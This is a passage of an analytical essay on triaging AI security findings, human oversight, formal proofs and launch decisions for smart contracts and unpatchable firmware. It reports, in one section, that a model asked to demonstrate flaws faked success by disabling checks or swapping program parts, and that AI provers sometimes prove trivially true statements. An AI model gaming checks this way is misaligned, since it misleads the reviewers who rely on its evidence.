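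A system that learns during deployment has another difficulty, because it gets expert verdicts only on the cases it defers. If it overestimates the model's accuracy, it accepts the model's answers and never receives the evidence that would correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a deliberately low estimate until enough verdicts have arrived, which sends more cases to experts at the start. Their analysis assumes that the experts are always right.

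### Choosing 50 findings out of 400

Suppose an AI search of several contracts escalates 400 uncertain findings, but experts can examine only 50 before launch. The figures below are invented.

| Suspected flaw | Findings | Chance each is real | Loss if real and missed | Expected loss per finding | Expected loss for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fee | 50 | 50% | $20,000 | $10,000 | $500,000 |
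| Theft of all deposits | 50 | 5% | $2,000,000 | $100,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Rounding error | 100 | 20% | $10,000 | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| Temporary lock-up | 200 | 2% | $50,000 | $1,000 | $200,000 |

Uncertainty is greatest at 50%, so ranking by uncertainty sends the experts to the fee errors. If they make no mistakes, they will confirm about 25 real flaws and prevent $500,000 of expected loss. Ranking by expected loss sends them to the possible thefts, where they will confirm two or three real flaws but prevent $5 million of expected loss. A team that judged its experts by the number of flaws they confirmed would choose the wrong ranking.

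The gap is this large only if developers ignore every finding that the experts don't review. Suppose developers instead treat an unreviewed finding as real whenever that is cheaper than ignoring it, with each false alarm costing $4,000. The remaining expected cost, excluding the experts' pay, is then $590,000 if the experts review the fee errors and $500,000 if they review the possible thefts.

The expected-loss ranking also depends on the severity estimates. If the reviewer exaggerates the damage from harmless findings, they will fill the 50 places.

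### How auditors and tool makers use people

AI reviewers sometimes exaggerate the severity of their findings. zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 2* describes the security company's search for flaws in OpenVM, software that produces a short mathematical proof that a program ran correctly. In plain runs, two Claude Opus versions and two Codex versions made valid observations and confidently rated several as critical or high, but none was exploitable. The company then used its own AI auditor, zkao, which ran for more than nine and a half hours and returned many findings. Staff didn't have time to examine them all in depth, but one stood out on a quick pass and proved to be a critical flaw.

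zkSecurity treats such output as candidate findings. Its staff confirm that an issue is real and exploitable, work out which projects it affects and handle disclosure. They can't always keep up. In a later project, zkSecurity used one model to audit a cryptography library and another to check the results, and then reversed the roles. This produced 30 findings. The company describes four in detail and says that the rest were fixed before it had time to validate them.

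The company also tried to save time by asking a model to demonstrate each flaw. The model often made demonstrations succeed even when the flaw wasn't real, for example by disabling checks or replacing parts of the program. Checking these demonstrations took longer than assessing the original reports. A demonstration is strong evidence only if it attacks the code as it will be released.

Other demonstrations are more convincing. *Finding a vulnerability in Starknet's zero-knowledge proof system with our AI auditor* (Sun, 2026) reports that an AI auditor at the company Axiom found a severe flaw in the system that secures Starknet, a blockchain with $400 million in user assets. The auditor confirmed the flaw by forging a proof. Even so, Axiom uses AI auditing on its own code alongside human review and formal verification.

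Code Review also leaves the final decision to a person. According to Anthropic's training course, a code owner must approve the change. Anthropic built the tool because its engineers' code output had tripled in a year and many changes were getting only a quick skim. The share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. That increase doesn't show whether approvers now read the code more carefully or rely on the tool to read it for them.

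### Mistakes people make as the last check

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system's advice too much. The clearest evidence comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments in which people reading medical images became much less accurate when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In another trial, wrong advice misled even physicians trained in AI. Relying on AI may also weaken people's ability to work without it. In one colonoscopy study, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before AI became routine and 22.4% afterwards.

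Sánchez cautions that these findings come from single or limited studies and don't establish how large or lasting the effects are. People can also underuse good advice. In a trial of diagnostic reasoning, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%.

If contract auditors react in the same way, they will search less thoroughly after a clean AI report, so their miss rate will be highest on the flaws that the AI also missed. One precaution is to hide the AI's verdict from them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes an earlier trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. This works for a fresh search of the code, but an expert checking a particular finding has to see that finding.

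People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, as experiments on visual search have repeatedly found. Radiologists face this problem constantly. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, they interpret hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer. Reading code is a different task, so the size of the effect may differ.

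Ranking cases by expected loss can lower the share of real flaws among those the experts review. In the example above, only 5% of the possible thefts are real, compared with half of the possible fee errors. Even if that rarity made the experts miss half of the real thefts, they would still prevent $2.5 million of expected loss, five times as much as they could by checking the possible fee errors and catching every real one.

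Alarm fatigue occurs when repeated false alarms make people less responsive to later warnings. The evidence for it in software is mostly indirect. OpenAI's account of developers bypassing noisy tools and the curl team's heavy workload are consistent with it, but neither shows how many real flaws tired reviewers dismiss.

### What breast-cancer screening can teach

Breast-cancer screening is the best-tested example of AI deciding how much human attention each case receives. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, the AI scored each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The second reading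 therefore went to the cases with the highest risk, which are not necessarily the most uncertain.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The detection and workload figures come from an earlier analysis of the same trial.

| Outcome | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
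| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (recall) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose between a normal screening and the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 with AI and 93 without. The trial's aim was to rule out an increase of 20% or more. The plausible range ran from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase, so the trial met its aim but didn't prove that AI reduces interval cancers. It also didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

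A Dutch study went further and let AI decide some cases alone. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes how researchers applied this strategy to 41,469 past mammograms, using half of the data to set thresholds and half to test them. The AI estimated both the chance of cancer and its own uncertainty. If it was certain, its verdict stood. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram.

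The AI was certain about 38% of the mammograms. The strategy would have detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 under standard reading, and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 for further tests, compared with 23.9. On the cases it decided, the AI's sensitivity was 85.4%, below the 88.9% of two radiologists. These results come from a simulation on old data, and the researchers want a prospective trial.

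An AI that is worse than a radiologist overall can still improve results when the two work together. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) simulated a strategy in Germany in which the AI decided only the cases it was confident about and radiologists read the rest. On data from two new screening sites, the AI alone was less accurate than a single radiologist, but the combination raised sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.0 over the radiologist alone. The company that developed the system funded the study. The data excluded cancers missed at screening, so the study couldn't test the AI on the cases that matter most when people are the last check.

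These results apply only partly to code. Screening programmes can follow women for two years and count the cancers they missed, while a flaw in a contract may stay hidden until someone exploits it. Later screenings also give doctors another chance to find a missed cancer, but a flaw found later in a permanent contract may be impossible to repair. Attackers can also adapt to the AI, while tumours do not.

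A second human reading is also far more expensive for contracts, because an audit can occupy several people for weeks, while a radiologist can read hundreds of images in a week. The acceptable error rate may also be much lower for contracts. MASAI's rate of 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, or about 0.16%, is more than 12 times the 0.0125% clearing threshold for the $8 million contract.

### Asking a second model instead

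A second model is far cheaper than a second expert, and the rule for deferral applies to it in the same way. Its value depends on how many flaws it catches among those that the first model missed. If two reviewers have miss rates m₁ and m₂, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both miss a flaw is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If two reviewers each miss 20% of flaws, together they miss 4% when their errors are independent, 12% when the correlation is 0.5, and 20% when they always miss the same flaws.

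In Peng and colleagues' test on 22 real attacks, all eight configurations missed the same four flaws, which suggests that their errors are substantially correlated. Even if every configuration had missed 70% of the flaws, as the worst one did, independent errors would have left only about one that all eight missed. Some configurations may have shared a model or similar tools, and some flaws are harder for everyone to find.

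People and AI also share blind spots. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) compared two versions of a mammogram reader. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers detected at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which radiologists had not caught, the share was 45.0% with the older version and 44.5% with the newer one. The upgrade helped mainly with cancers that people were already finding. Some interval cancers may not have been visible at screening, but the AI still gave its highest score to almost half of all interval cancers, so it could catch some that radiologists miss.

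Changing the review method may help more than changing the model. In the OpenVM case, four model versions from two companies missed the critical flaw in plain runs. The tool that found it, zkao, compares code with academic research and known attacks, and its agents share information about how parts of the program depend on one another. This is one case, reported by a company that sells the tool, but it fits the finding that AI reviewers often miss flaws involving several contracts.

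Suppose a first model finds nothing in the $8 million contract, but a 0.1% chance of a serious flaw remains. A second model costs $20 to run and catches 80% of flaws overall, but only 30% of those the first model misses. Running it reduces the expected loss from $8,000 to $5,600, which is well worth $20. If the second model also finds nothing, the team has no specific flaw to fix and must either clear the contract or pay for another review. A $1,000 expert is worth hiring if they would catch at least 18% of the flaws that both models miss.

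Dedaub's auditors missed at least a fifth of the serious flaws in their test, so the second model is still needed even with human reviewers. zkSecurity recommends running its AI auditor before a human audit, to remove avoidable problems, and again afterwards. The company also acknowledges that its AI auditors missed some bugs its staff found later. If nobody can change the contract after launch, the human audit and the second scan have to finish before then.

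## Deciding to deploy, delay or limit after a clean report

When the reviews are over and the developers have fixed the reported flaws, the team has a clean report. The team can then release the contract, wait for more evidence, or release it with limits on how much it can lose. The right choice depends mainly on how many flaws are likely to remain.

### What a clean report proves

Dedaub's repeat of its old audits gives a rough idea of how many serious flaws can remain after a review. The six Solidity projects contained 22 known serious flaws, and all the agents together found 16 (73%). Developers who fixed those 16 and released the code would have shipped the other six, an average of one per project. If each of the six was equally likely to be in any project, about two projects would have had none. A typical agent's recall was 45%, so developers who used only one would have shipped about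 12 of the flaws, or two per project.

The risk remaining after a clean report also depends on the code's history. Suppose a reviewer finds 73% of flaws and raises no false alarms. If 10% of similar contracts start with a serious flaw, a clean report lowers the chance of one to 2.9%. If earlier audits have already brought the chance down to 1%, the same report leaves it at 0.27%, or somewhat higher if the surviving flaws are harder to find. *The triage is the product* (Baxevanis, 2026) describes how the Ethereum Foundation's security team runs AI agents on the software that Ethereum depends on. On mature, heavily audited code, almost none of the agents' candidate flaws survive checking, which Baxevanis considers "a real result".

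A clean AI report is weaker evidence against bugs that involve several steps that are each valid alone but harmful in a certain order. Baxevanis calls these the most expensive bugs and warns that a single agent session is bad at finding them. The team gets better results when agents only suggest suspicious sequences and a separate test program runs them.

A report also covers only one version of the code. Beyer lists Nomad among the audited projects whose live code differed from what the auditors had reviewed. Nomad, a bridge, lost $190 million in August 2022 because of an error in initialisation, the step that sets a contract's starting values.

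zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* describes two live systems with a similar problem. Both used programs that check short cryptographic proofs, and nobody had properly finished the one-time setup that these programs rely on. Well-meaning hackers exploited one system to rescue about $1.5 million, and someone drained 5 ether from the other. Audits usually exclude this setup, although zkSecurity says that a very simple AI prompt detects the mistake immediately. A team therefore needs to review the exact code, settings and keys that it will deploy.

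Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security Report* goes further, concluding that previous audits, years of history and the amount of money held all failed to predict which projects attackers would exploit. As with Beyer's 48%, this is hard to interpret without knowing how many projects that weren't exploited had audits. The report does show that contract bugs remain common. They caused 44 of the quarter's 67 incidents but only about 11% of the losses, averaging roughly $2 million per contract-bug incident.

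### Estimating the flaws nobody found

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate a total from the overlap between two independent counts, can indicate how many flaws remain. In Dedaub's test, the auditors listed 61 serious flaws and the agents listed 48, with 32 in common. This overlap implies a total of about 92, including about 15 that neither group listed.

Chapman's version of the formula, which corrects for small samples, gives a total of 91 flaws, with a standard error of about six. Even if every assumption held, the number of flaws in neither list could plausibly be from 2 to 26.

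*"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) traces the method's use in software to Eick and colleagues, who applied it to 13 reviews of requirements and designs. They couldn't check their estimates because nobody knew how many defects the documents contained. Briand and colleagues later compared many versions of the method on four documents with known defect counts. They had put back into each document 15 to 29 defects that people had made while writing it or found later in development.

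The versions of the method differ in whether they treat reviewers as equally skilled and bugs as equally easy to find. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018), which uses the method to predict how many bugs a crowd of testers has left to find, sorts the versions into four types on this basis. The two-list formula allows for unequal reviewers but assumes that every bug is equally easy to find.

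People and AI tend to find the same easy flaws, so that assumption makes the estimate of 15 too low, and the error can be large. In an invented example, a project has 40 easy flaws and 60 hard ones. Each of two reviewers has a 90% chance of finding any given easy flaw and a 20% chance of finding any given hard one. Each reviewer finds about 48 flaws, and about 35 are on both lists. The formula then estimates a total of 66 flaws, with five on neither list, when the true total is 100, with 39 on neither.

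Dedaub's results show signs of the same problem, because the agents caught most of the critical and high-severity flaws that the auditors found but fewer than half of the medium ones. Applying the formula to each severity group separately partly corrects for this.

| Severity | Found by people | Found by AI | Found by both | Estimated total | In neither list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical or high | 22 | 19 | 17 | 24.6 | 0.6 |
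| Medium | 39 | 29 | 15 | 75.4 | 22.4 |
| Sum of the two groups | 61 | 48 | 32 | 100 | 23 |

The estimate of unseen flaws rises from about 15 to 23, or almost three per project, though nearly all the extra ones are medium severity. Even the higher estimate is probably too low, since some flaws in each group are easier to find than others. Dedaub also checked only each agent's ten most severe findings per audit, so the agents may have found other real flaws that nobody confirmed.

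Matching errors can push the estimate the other way. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* points out that ecologists have long known that misidentifying animals distorts their counts. Dedaub used an AI system to match the agents' findings to the auditors'. If it had overlooked four matches, the true overlap would be 36, and the single formula would give an estimate of only about eight flaws missing from both lists, instead of 15.

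With more reviewers, researchers can use versions of the method that allow for some flaws being harder to find than others. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) describes using the method to decide when an inspection can stop, and says that suitable estimates need at least four inspectors. A team could easily run four AI agents, but they would probably miss many of the same flaws, and no version of the method can count flaws that every reviewer is certain to miss.

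The method also can't work from a clean report alone. According to *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), the calculation needs the number of defects each inspector found alone and the number both found. If two reviewers find nothing, the basic formula divides zero by zero. A team therefore has to keep each reviewer's list from before it fixed anything. For a contract of a few hundred lines, even those lists may contain only two or three flaws, too few for a useful estimate.

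### What a machine-checked proof adds

Formal verification gives a different kind of evidence from a review, because a valid proof holds for every possible input. In a language such as Lean, a computer checks each step of the proof.

*Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI* (Dahlgren, 2026) describes how the security company Trail of Bits combined proofs with an ordinary review to audit the Miden virtual machine, which runs programs and lets others confirm with little computation that they ran correctly. Part of the review covered Miden's core library, a set of cryptographic routines written in Miden's assembly language. This language is hard to read because its instructions take their inputs from a shared stack of values without naming them.

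The code was unfinished, so Trail of Bits had six months to prepare. Its AI agents built tools to navigate the code, translate parts of it into a more readable form and search it for errors. They also wrote a Lean model of the machine's executor, the part that carries out instructions.

The tools exposed security flaws. In one case, the code accepted a value from the prover (the party that runs a program and vouches for the result) without checking it. A dishonest prover could have forged signatures and stolen money from account holders. The Lean work also produced 95 machine-checked proofs of correctness, which cover a large part of the core library.

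The proofs are strong evidence about the routines they cover, but they don't cover the whole library or the rest of Miden. They also apply to a model of the executor, so a proven routine could still give wrong results if the real executor differs from the model.

Something similar happened with another virtual machine, SP1 Hypercube. In October 2025 its developer, Succinct, and the security company Nethermind announced that they had verified the machine's core, covering 62 kinds of instruction. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) reports that a standard set of 64 tests later exposed a bug in one of those instructions, a jump. The official specification requires the machine to set the last binary digit of the destination address to zero, but SP1 skipped this step.

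The proof was valid, but it assumed that the destination was always a multiple of four, which excluded the inputs that would have revealed the bug. An ordinary test caught it. According to a comment in the code, a newer version could prove the assumption. Gunton thinks the practical effect may be small because compilers almost never produce addresses that aren't multiples of four.

Gunton also lists what anyone relying on such proofs must trust, including Lean's own logic and checker, the specification, the tools that translate the program into Lean, and the statement and assumptions of each theorem. Baxevanis adds that AI agents sometimes prove statements that are trivially true whatever the code does. The computer accepts these proofs, but they give no evidence about the program.

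The savings contract shows why it matters which statement a team proves. A team might prove that each withdrawal pays the correct amount to within one unit of currency. A contract with the rounding flaw could satisfy that statement and still let an attacker gain one unit at a time, thousands of times. A better statement would be that no sequence of deposits and withdrawals pays a user more than the contract owes.

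Suppose that after all other reviews, the $8 million contract has a 0.1% chance of a serious flaw. A proof covers the kinds of flaw that account for 80% of this risk. If a flaw of those kinds exists, there is a 2% chance that the proof misses it because of a faulty model or assumption. The remaining chance of a serious flaw is 0.1% × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.02), or about 0.022%. The proof has removed almost four-fifths of the risk, but the chance is still above the 0.0125% threshold. A perfect proof would lower it only to 0.02%, because most of the remaining risk comes from properties that nobody specified.

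AI has greatly reduced the work such proofs take. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. In *AlphaProof Code* (2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues proved security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. Proofs about machine code don't depend on the compiler having translated the source correctly. In a blockchain project, working at this level would mean proving properties of the code stored on the chain.

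People still have to decide what to prove. The Signal work contains about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that readers must trust. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the hard part is now choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. They work for a company that sells formal verification, but the SP1 bug supports their point.

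### The value of waiting

If some risk remains, the team may want to wait for more evidence. Two economics papers from 1974 explain when waiting is worthwhile. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore. They concluded that if people will learn more later, a decision based only on the average outcomes expected today will favour the irreversible choice too often, because it ignores the value of being able to use that knowledge. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion separately in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

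A two-period example shows how this works. The figures are invented, apart from the $8 million cost of a miss carried over from earlier:

- Launching the contract is worth $100,000 to the team if there is no flaw.
- After a clean report, the chance of a serious flaw is 1%.
- Waiting a month for another review costs $10,000, including the reviewer's fee.
- The new review would catch 60% of the remaining flaws, and fixing them costs almost nothing.

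Waiting is worth more than launching now, although launching now looks like a good decision when judged alone. Launching now is worth $100,000 minus an expected loss of $80,000, or $20,000. Waiting costs $10,000 but cuts the expected loss to $32,000, so it is worth $58,000.

Suppose the team could patch the contract after launch. The team could then launch today, run the same review during the first month and repair whatever the review found. If 10% of the expected loss from a flaw would occur in that month, launching now is worth $63,200.

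| | Launch now | Wait a month |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can patch the contract | $20,000 | $58,000 |
| The team can patch it | $63,200 | $58,000 |

The chance of a flaw is the same in both rows, but waiting is better only when the contract is permanent. If the month brought no new information, waiting would be worth $10,000, less than launching now. The information adds $48,000 to the value of waiting, which Arrow and Fisher call quasi-option value. It makes caution worthwhile even for a team that cares only about average results.

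The general condition for waiting in this example is

p × c × s × M > D

Here p is the chance of a serious flaw, c is the chance that the new review would catch it, and M is the cost of a miss. D is the cost of waiting, and s is the share of the loss that a fix after launch could not prevent. For the permanent contract, s is 1 and waiting saves $48,000. For the contract the team can patch, s is 0.1 and waiting saves $4,800, which is less than the $10,000 cost of waiting.

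Irreversibility alone therefore doesn't justify a delay. The new review must be able to find something that changes the decision. With these figures, it has to catch at least 12.5% of the remaining flaws, which running the same model again with the same blind spots might not do. The chance of a flaw must also be high enough, because at 0.0125% another month of review would save only $600.

The formula also shows when to stop reviewing and launch. After one month without a new finding, the chance of a flaw is about 0.4%, and a second month with an equally good review would save about $19,000. After the second month, the chance is about 0.16%, and a third would save less than $8,000, so the team should launch. It should probably launch sooner if each review finds a smaller share of the remaining flaws.

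Waiting for better models is harder to justify. In the four months between Dedaub's two tests, the number of known Solidity flaws that the agents found together rose from 13 to 16, a net gain of three when the older agents had missed nine. In the example, catching a third of the remaining flaws would save about $27,000, but a four-month delay would cost $40,000. Bringing in a human expert who is available next week would usually be worth more than waiting months for a better model.

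The savings contract has less at stake. Missing a serious flaw would cost $252,000 on average. A week's delay costs $3,000, made up of $2,000 in lost fees and $1,000 for an expert who catches 60% of the remaining flaws. The delay is worthwhile only if the chance of a serious flaw is above about 2%.

Delay can also put depositors' money at risk if the new contract replaces an old one. Suppose the old contract holds $2 million and thieves have a 2% chance of emptying it each month. The expected loss from waiting a month is $40,000, slightly more than the $38,000 the team would gain by waiting, so it should launch now.

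Not launching can be irreversible too. The company may run out of money, or users may settle permanently on a competitor's product. In the example, waiting a month would still be better unless it carried more than about a 56% chance of losing the opportunity. That threshold would be much lower if the launch were worth more or the risk of a flaw were smaller. Arrow and Fisher's argument supports delay only when launching closes off more valuable options than waiting does.

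### Limiting the release

A team can sometimes launch with less risk by limiting how much money a flaw could expose or by keeping some power to respond.

| Control | What it limits | When it fails | Risk it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit cap | The money exposed | The flaw reaches money outside the contract | The team raises the cap too early |
| Pause function | Loss after someone notices an attack | The attack finishes too quickly | A misused key can freeze deposits |
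| Delay on withdrawals | The speed of a theft | Nobody notices or can cancel it | Users can't leave quickly |
| Delay on upgrades | Harm from a malicious upgrade | Users don't notice the change | Urgent fixes arrive late |
| Upgradeable contract | The time a flaw stays in use | An attacker acts before the fix | A thief can replace the code |

A deposit cap has the most predictable effect. If the loss is proportional to deposits, capping them at 2.5% of the planned total reduces the cost of a missed flaw from $8 million to $200,000. With a 1% chance of a flaw, the expected loss falls from $80,000 to $2,000. The earlier threshold for clearing the contract without a $1,000 expert review rises from a 0.0125% chance of a flaw to 0.5%.

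The cap limits only the funds the contract holds. Many contracts also have permission to take tokens from users' wallets, and a flaw in that part of the code could expose much more. The team also has to decide when to raise the cap. A month without an attack is weak evidence that the contract is safe, because an attacker who has found a flaw may wait for larger deposits. If such an attacker had only a 5% chance of striking during that month, the absence of an attack would lower the chance of a flaw from 1% to 0.95%.

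A pause function lets an authorised person stop some or all of the contract. If it would prevent half of the expected loss, it would only double the clearing threshold, to 0.025%. Many attacks finish in a single transaction, before anyone can react. A delay on withdrawals gives people time to react, but only helps if somebody is watching and can cancel a withdrawal. Pausing withdrawals also stops honest users from taking their money out, but exempting withdrawals from the pause may let the thief withdraw too.

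In the two-period example, being able to upgrade the contract raised the value of launching now by $43,200. But anyone who takes control of upgrades can replace the contract's code and may be able to steal everything. If this risk adds more than a 0.54% chance of losing $8 million, it outweighs the benefit.

The disguised upgrade in the Bybit theft is an example of that danger. Beyer also lists the $181 million theft from Beanstalk in 2022, in which an attacker borrowed enough votes to control the project's governance. A delay before upgrades protects users only if they recognise what the upgrade will do.

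Upgradeable code also gives developers more ways to make mistakes. Beyer found that the share of audit findings involving initialisation or upgradeability rose from about 4% in 2022 to about 11%. Beyer links the increase to the spread of proxies, which can go wrong if developers fail to set the starting values, give administrative powers to the wrong account, or let two versions store different data in the same place.

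The figures show that a team adding upgradeability needs to have the upgrade code reviewed as carefully as the rest, but the rise doesn't prove that upgradeable contracts are more dangerous overall. If more teams use proxies, auditors will find more proxy errors even if each contract is no worse than before. Some of the rise may also come from Beyer's classification method, which put some findings that would once have counted as general logic errors into more specific categories.

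Some teams keep the power to upgrade for a trial period and then give it up. This postpones the irreversible decision until people have used the contract and more reviewers have read it. The team should treat the date it gives up that power as the real release, and review the final version before then. Every upgrade during the trial needs a review too, since a clean report on the old version doesn't cover the new code.

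### Reviewing live contracts again

A clean report also becomes weaker evidence as models improve. Dedaub's agents found three extra flaws after four months, or one for every two Solidity projects. Attackers can use the newer models too, and a permanent contract has to withstand their attacks for as long as it holds money. Its owners should repeat the review soon after a much stronger model becomes available.

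The scan is cheap, but checking its findings usually costs more. Nethermind's AuditAgent produced about 20 findings per project on EVMbench. If each took $100 to check, a repeat review would cost about $2,000. If finding a contract's flaw in time would save $4 million, the review would be worthwhile as long as it had more than a one-in-2,000 chance of finding it in time.

Good records reduce this burden. Baxevanis reports that without a running list of known, fixed and rejected findings, agents keep rediscovering the same closed issues. The Ethereum Foundation's team also records what produced each finding and which version of the code it concerns, so that someone can run the test again months later. But a rejected finding sometimes deserves another look, because a newer model may be able to demonstrate an attack that an older one only flagged as possible.

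The team's options then depend on the powers it kept at launch. It may be able to upgrade the contract, pause it or stop new deposits. If it kept none of these powers, it can warn depositors to withdraw or ask well-meaning hackers to move the money to safety, as happened with one system that zkSecurity describes. Attackers who see a public warning will learn that a flaw exists, and with current models they may find it within hours. A private warning may reach only the largest depositors, leaving everyone else's money in the contract.

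## Firmware and boot code that cannot be patched

The owners of a flawed smart contract can sometimes move the deposits to safety, but a chip maker may not learn of a flaw until millions of devices are in other people's hands. Its options then depend on which part of the device contains the flaw.

### What a maker can change after sale

Firmware is the built-in software that runs a device's hardware. The boot code, which runs first, usually cannot be changed after the chip is made.

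Fuses are a small area of memory in which each bit can change only once. *vvv faq*, which covers the fuses in the Nintendo Switch games console, explains that a fuse conducts electricity until a high current "blows" it. The factory uses fuses to permanently store each console's keys and settings. It can also use them to store small corrections to the boot code, but only until it blows the fuse that allows such changes, according to HotHardware's *Nintendo Switch With BootROM Patch Hits Retail And Stymies Homebrew Folks*.

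Makers can usually update the rest of the firmware, but an attacker may try to reinstall an old version with a known flaw. Rollback protection is meant to prevent this. *How the Nintendo Switch prevents downgrades by irreparably blowing its own fuses* describes one method. The console blows more fuses as it installs updates, and older firmware won't start if more fuses have blown than it expects. But users can't go back if an update is flawed, so the maker has to write another update.

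### Three flaws in boot code

| Flaw | Public since | Devices affected | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegra X1 boot flaw | April 2018 | Nintendo Switch, some Cisco meeting-room systems | Physical, through the USB port |
| checkm8 | September 2019 | iPhone 4S to iPhone X, some iPads, iPods, Apple Watches and Apple TVs | Physical, with the device connected to a computer |
| usbliter8 | June 2026 | Devices with Apple's A12, A13, S4 and S5 chips | Physical |

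A flaw in Nvidia's Tegra X1 processor affected both Cisco and Nintendo products, but Nintendo could protect only new consoles. Cisco (2018) released an update that permanently disables the recovery mode an attacker would need, even if the customer later reinstalls older software. Cisco knew of no malicious use of the flaw. Engadget's *Nintendo reportedly closes 'unpatchable' flaw in new Switch units* (2018) describes corrected units reaching shops within three months, but PC Perspective's *Thou shalt not have unapproved fun on thy Nintendo Switch* (2018) quotes a report that the same fix was impossible on the tens of millions already sold. The person with physical access to a console is usually its owner, who may want to run unapproved software, so much of the cost of the flaw fell on Nintendo through piracy.

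Hatleback, Dormann and Manion, writing for the security centre CERT/CC, concluded that only replacing the device guarantees immunity to checkm8, a flaw in Apple's boot code. But the harm is limited, because restarting the device removes any changes an attacker has made to its software, and without the owner's PIN or fingerprint the attacker can't reach data protected by the Secure Enclave, a separate security processor. Trail of Bits' *Tethered jailbreaks are back* (2019) explains that Apple designed the Enclave to withstand another boot-code flaw. This decision reduced the harm from checkm8 before anyone had reported it.

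Apple had already fixed the flaw in the iPhone XS, XR and 11, but it was still selling the iPhone 8. To protect new units of that model, Apple would have needed new masks, the stencils used to print a chip's circuits. Trail of Bits thought Apple was unlikely to pay for them.

The XS, XR and 11 contain the A12 and A13 chips, which turned out to have their own boot-code flaw, usbliter8. MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026) calls it the first publicly known flaw of this kind since checkm8. By then the A12 had been on sale for more than seven years, so a long period without a known attack is weak evidence that boot code is sound. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Unpatchable BootROM Flaw Impacts Apple A12, A13 Chips*, usbliter8 combines a hardware flaw in the USB controller with a configuration flaw in the boot code, so a reviewer that read only the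 boot code might have found nothing seriously wrong.

### How chip makers decide that a design is ready

Engineers describe a chip in code, test that description in simulation and then pay a factory to make it. Sign-off is the decision that testing can stop. OpenTitan, an open-source project that designs security chips, publishes its sign-off rules, and Open Secura's *Signoff Checklist* reproduces them. The table shows the main requirements for two of the stages.

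| Requirement | "Testing complete" | "Verification complete" |
|---|---|---|
| Code coverage | 90% | 100% |
| Functional coverage | 70% | 100% |
| Formal assertions proved | 90% | 100% |
| Nightly tests passing | 90% | 100%, for at least a week |

Code coverage is the share of the design that the tests exercise, and functional coverage is the share of planned situations that the tests have produced. Both differ from a reviewer's coverage, which is the share of cases on which it gives a verdict. A formal assertion is a statement about the design that a tool tries to prove.

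The checklist also requires a code review by an independent designer and a separate test plan for any boot code that the factory will burn into the chip. OpenTitan uses a lighter process for the software that controls each hardware block, because software is much easier to change.

In practice, 100% includes waivers, which are recorded decisions to accept unfinished items. OpenTitan's *HMAC Checklist* is the sign-off record for a block that authenticates messages. Two named reviewers completed the verification part in April 2025. Under one waiver, the team postponed a check on signals that pass between differently timed parts of the chip until the whole-chip review, because it had no tool for running the check on a single block. Under another, marked "Revisit later," it postponed an automated check of the block's registers.

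Commercial designers have similar rules. Chattar (2020), of the chip designer Arm, sets a target of 95% line and branch coverage, with every gap explained. Wood (2020), of the AI chip maker Graphcore, requires 100%, with waivers for any gaps, and a new review of the waivers each time a design goes to manufacture. Wood also requires more than ten times as many random tests as it took to find the last bug. If that bug took 1,000 tests to find, and the next 10,000 all pass, the chance that another such test will fail is at most about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. But this limit holds only for inputs like those the tests generate, and an attacker can choose other inputs.

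Recording every exception with a reason avoids one problem with AI filters, which can drop a finding without anyone knowing. But full coverage doesn't mean full recall, because a test can run a faulty line without checking the result that would reveal the fault. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) warns that a product can fail when its parts interact, even if the design reached its coverage targets and passed its formal checks.

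### What a second attempt costs

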